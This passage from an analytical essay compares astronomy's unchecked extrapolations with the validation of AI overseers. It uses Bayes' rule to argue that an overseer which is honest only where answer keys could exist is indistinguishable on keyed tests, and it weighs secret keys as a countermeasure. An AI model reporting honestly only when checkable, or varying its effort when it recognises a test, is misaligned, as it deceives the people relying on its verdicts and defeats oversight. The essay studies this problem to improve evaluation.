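Other sciences also rely on methods that researchers can check only on easier cases. Astronomers measure the distance to a nearby star from its apparent shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. Some stars pulsate, and the slower they pulsate, the brighter they are. Astronomers worked out this relation from stars with known distances, then used it to estimate distances to other galaxies, where the shift is too small to measure. Astronomers don't reject these estimates just because they can't check them directly.

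Astronomers have good reasons to extrapolate. Their methods overlap, so they can compare them on the same stars. Physics explains why the stars pulsate as they do, and other methods can reveal mistakes. For example, two ways of measuring how fast the universe is expanding currently disagree by about 8%, so astronomers know that one of them may contain an error.

People who use AI overseers could look for similar support by measuring how a method's success changes as tasks get harder, predicting how it will do at the next level of difficulty, and checking the prediction wherever they have an answer key.

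A tester could record several overseers' verdicts on the unproved manuscripts now and score those verdicts as Lean proofs arrive. OpenAI has said that it will keep adding such proofs, according to Infobae. The sample would be one-sided, because a false theorem never gets a valid Lean proof. The tester would learn about false alarms but little about misses, unless experts found errors or proved some of the claims false.

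The comparison with astronomy fails if a capable model behaves differently when nobody can check its work. A star's brightness doesn't depend on whether astronomers can measure its distance, but an overseer's honesty might depend on whether it expects to face a key, much as its effort might depend on whether it recognises a test. Take two hypotheses:

- *H*₁: the overseer reports honestly on every task.
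- *H*₂: it reports honestly only on tasks where people could have a key.

Both predict the same results, *E*, on every item with a key. By Bayes' rule,

P(*H*₁|*E*) / P(*H*₂|*E*) = [P(*E*|*H*₁) / P(*E*|*H*₂)] × [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)].

The first ratio on the right is 1, so a thousand perfect scores leave the odds between the two hypotheses exactly where they were.

The second hypothesis doesn't require a model that intends to deceive anyone. A company might train an overseer against answer keys where it has them and on people's approval where it doesn't. That training rewards correct verdicts on tasks with keys and convincing verdicts on the rest.

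The tester can make this behaviour harder by keeping some of her keys secret. If she has an unpublished Lean proof of a theorem, the overseer can't tell this from the manuscript. To be safe, it would have to report honestly on every manuscript for which such a proof might exist. Unpublished experimental results could serve the same purpose. But nobody can have a key for whether a research direction is worth pursuing or whether a safety argument is strong enough. A capable overseer may realise this, and then the secret keys give it no reason to be honest on those tasks.
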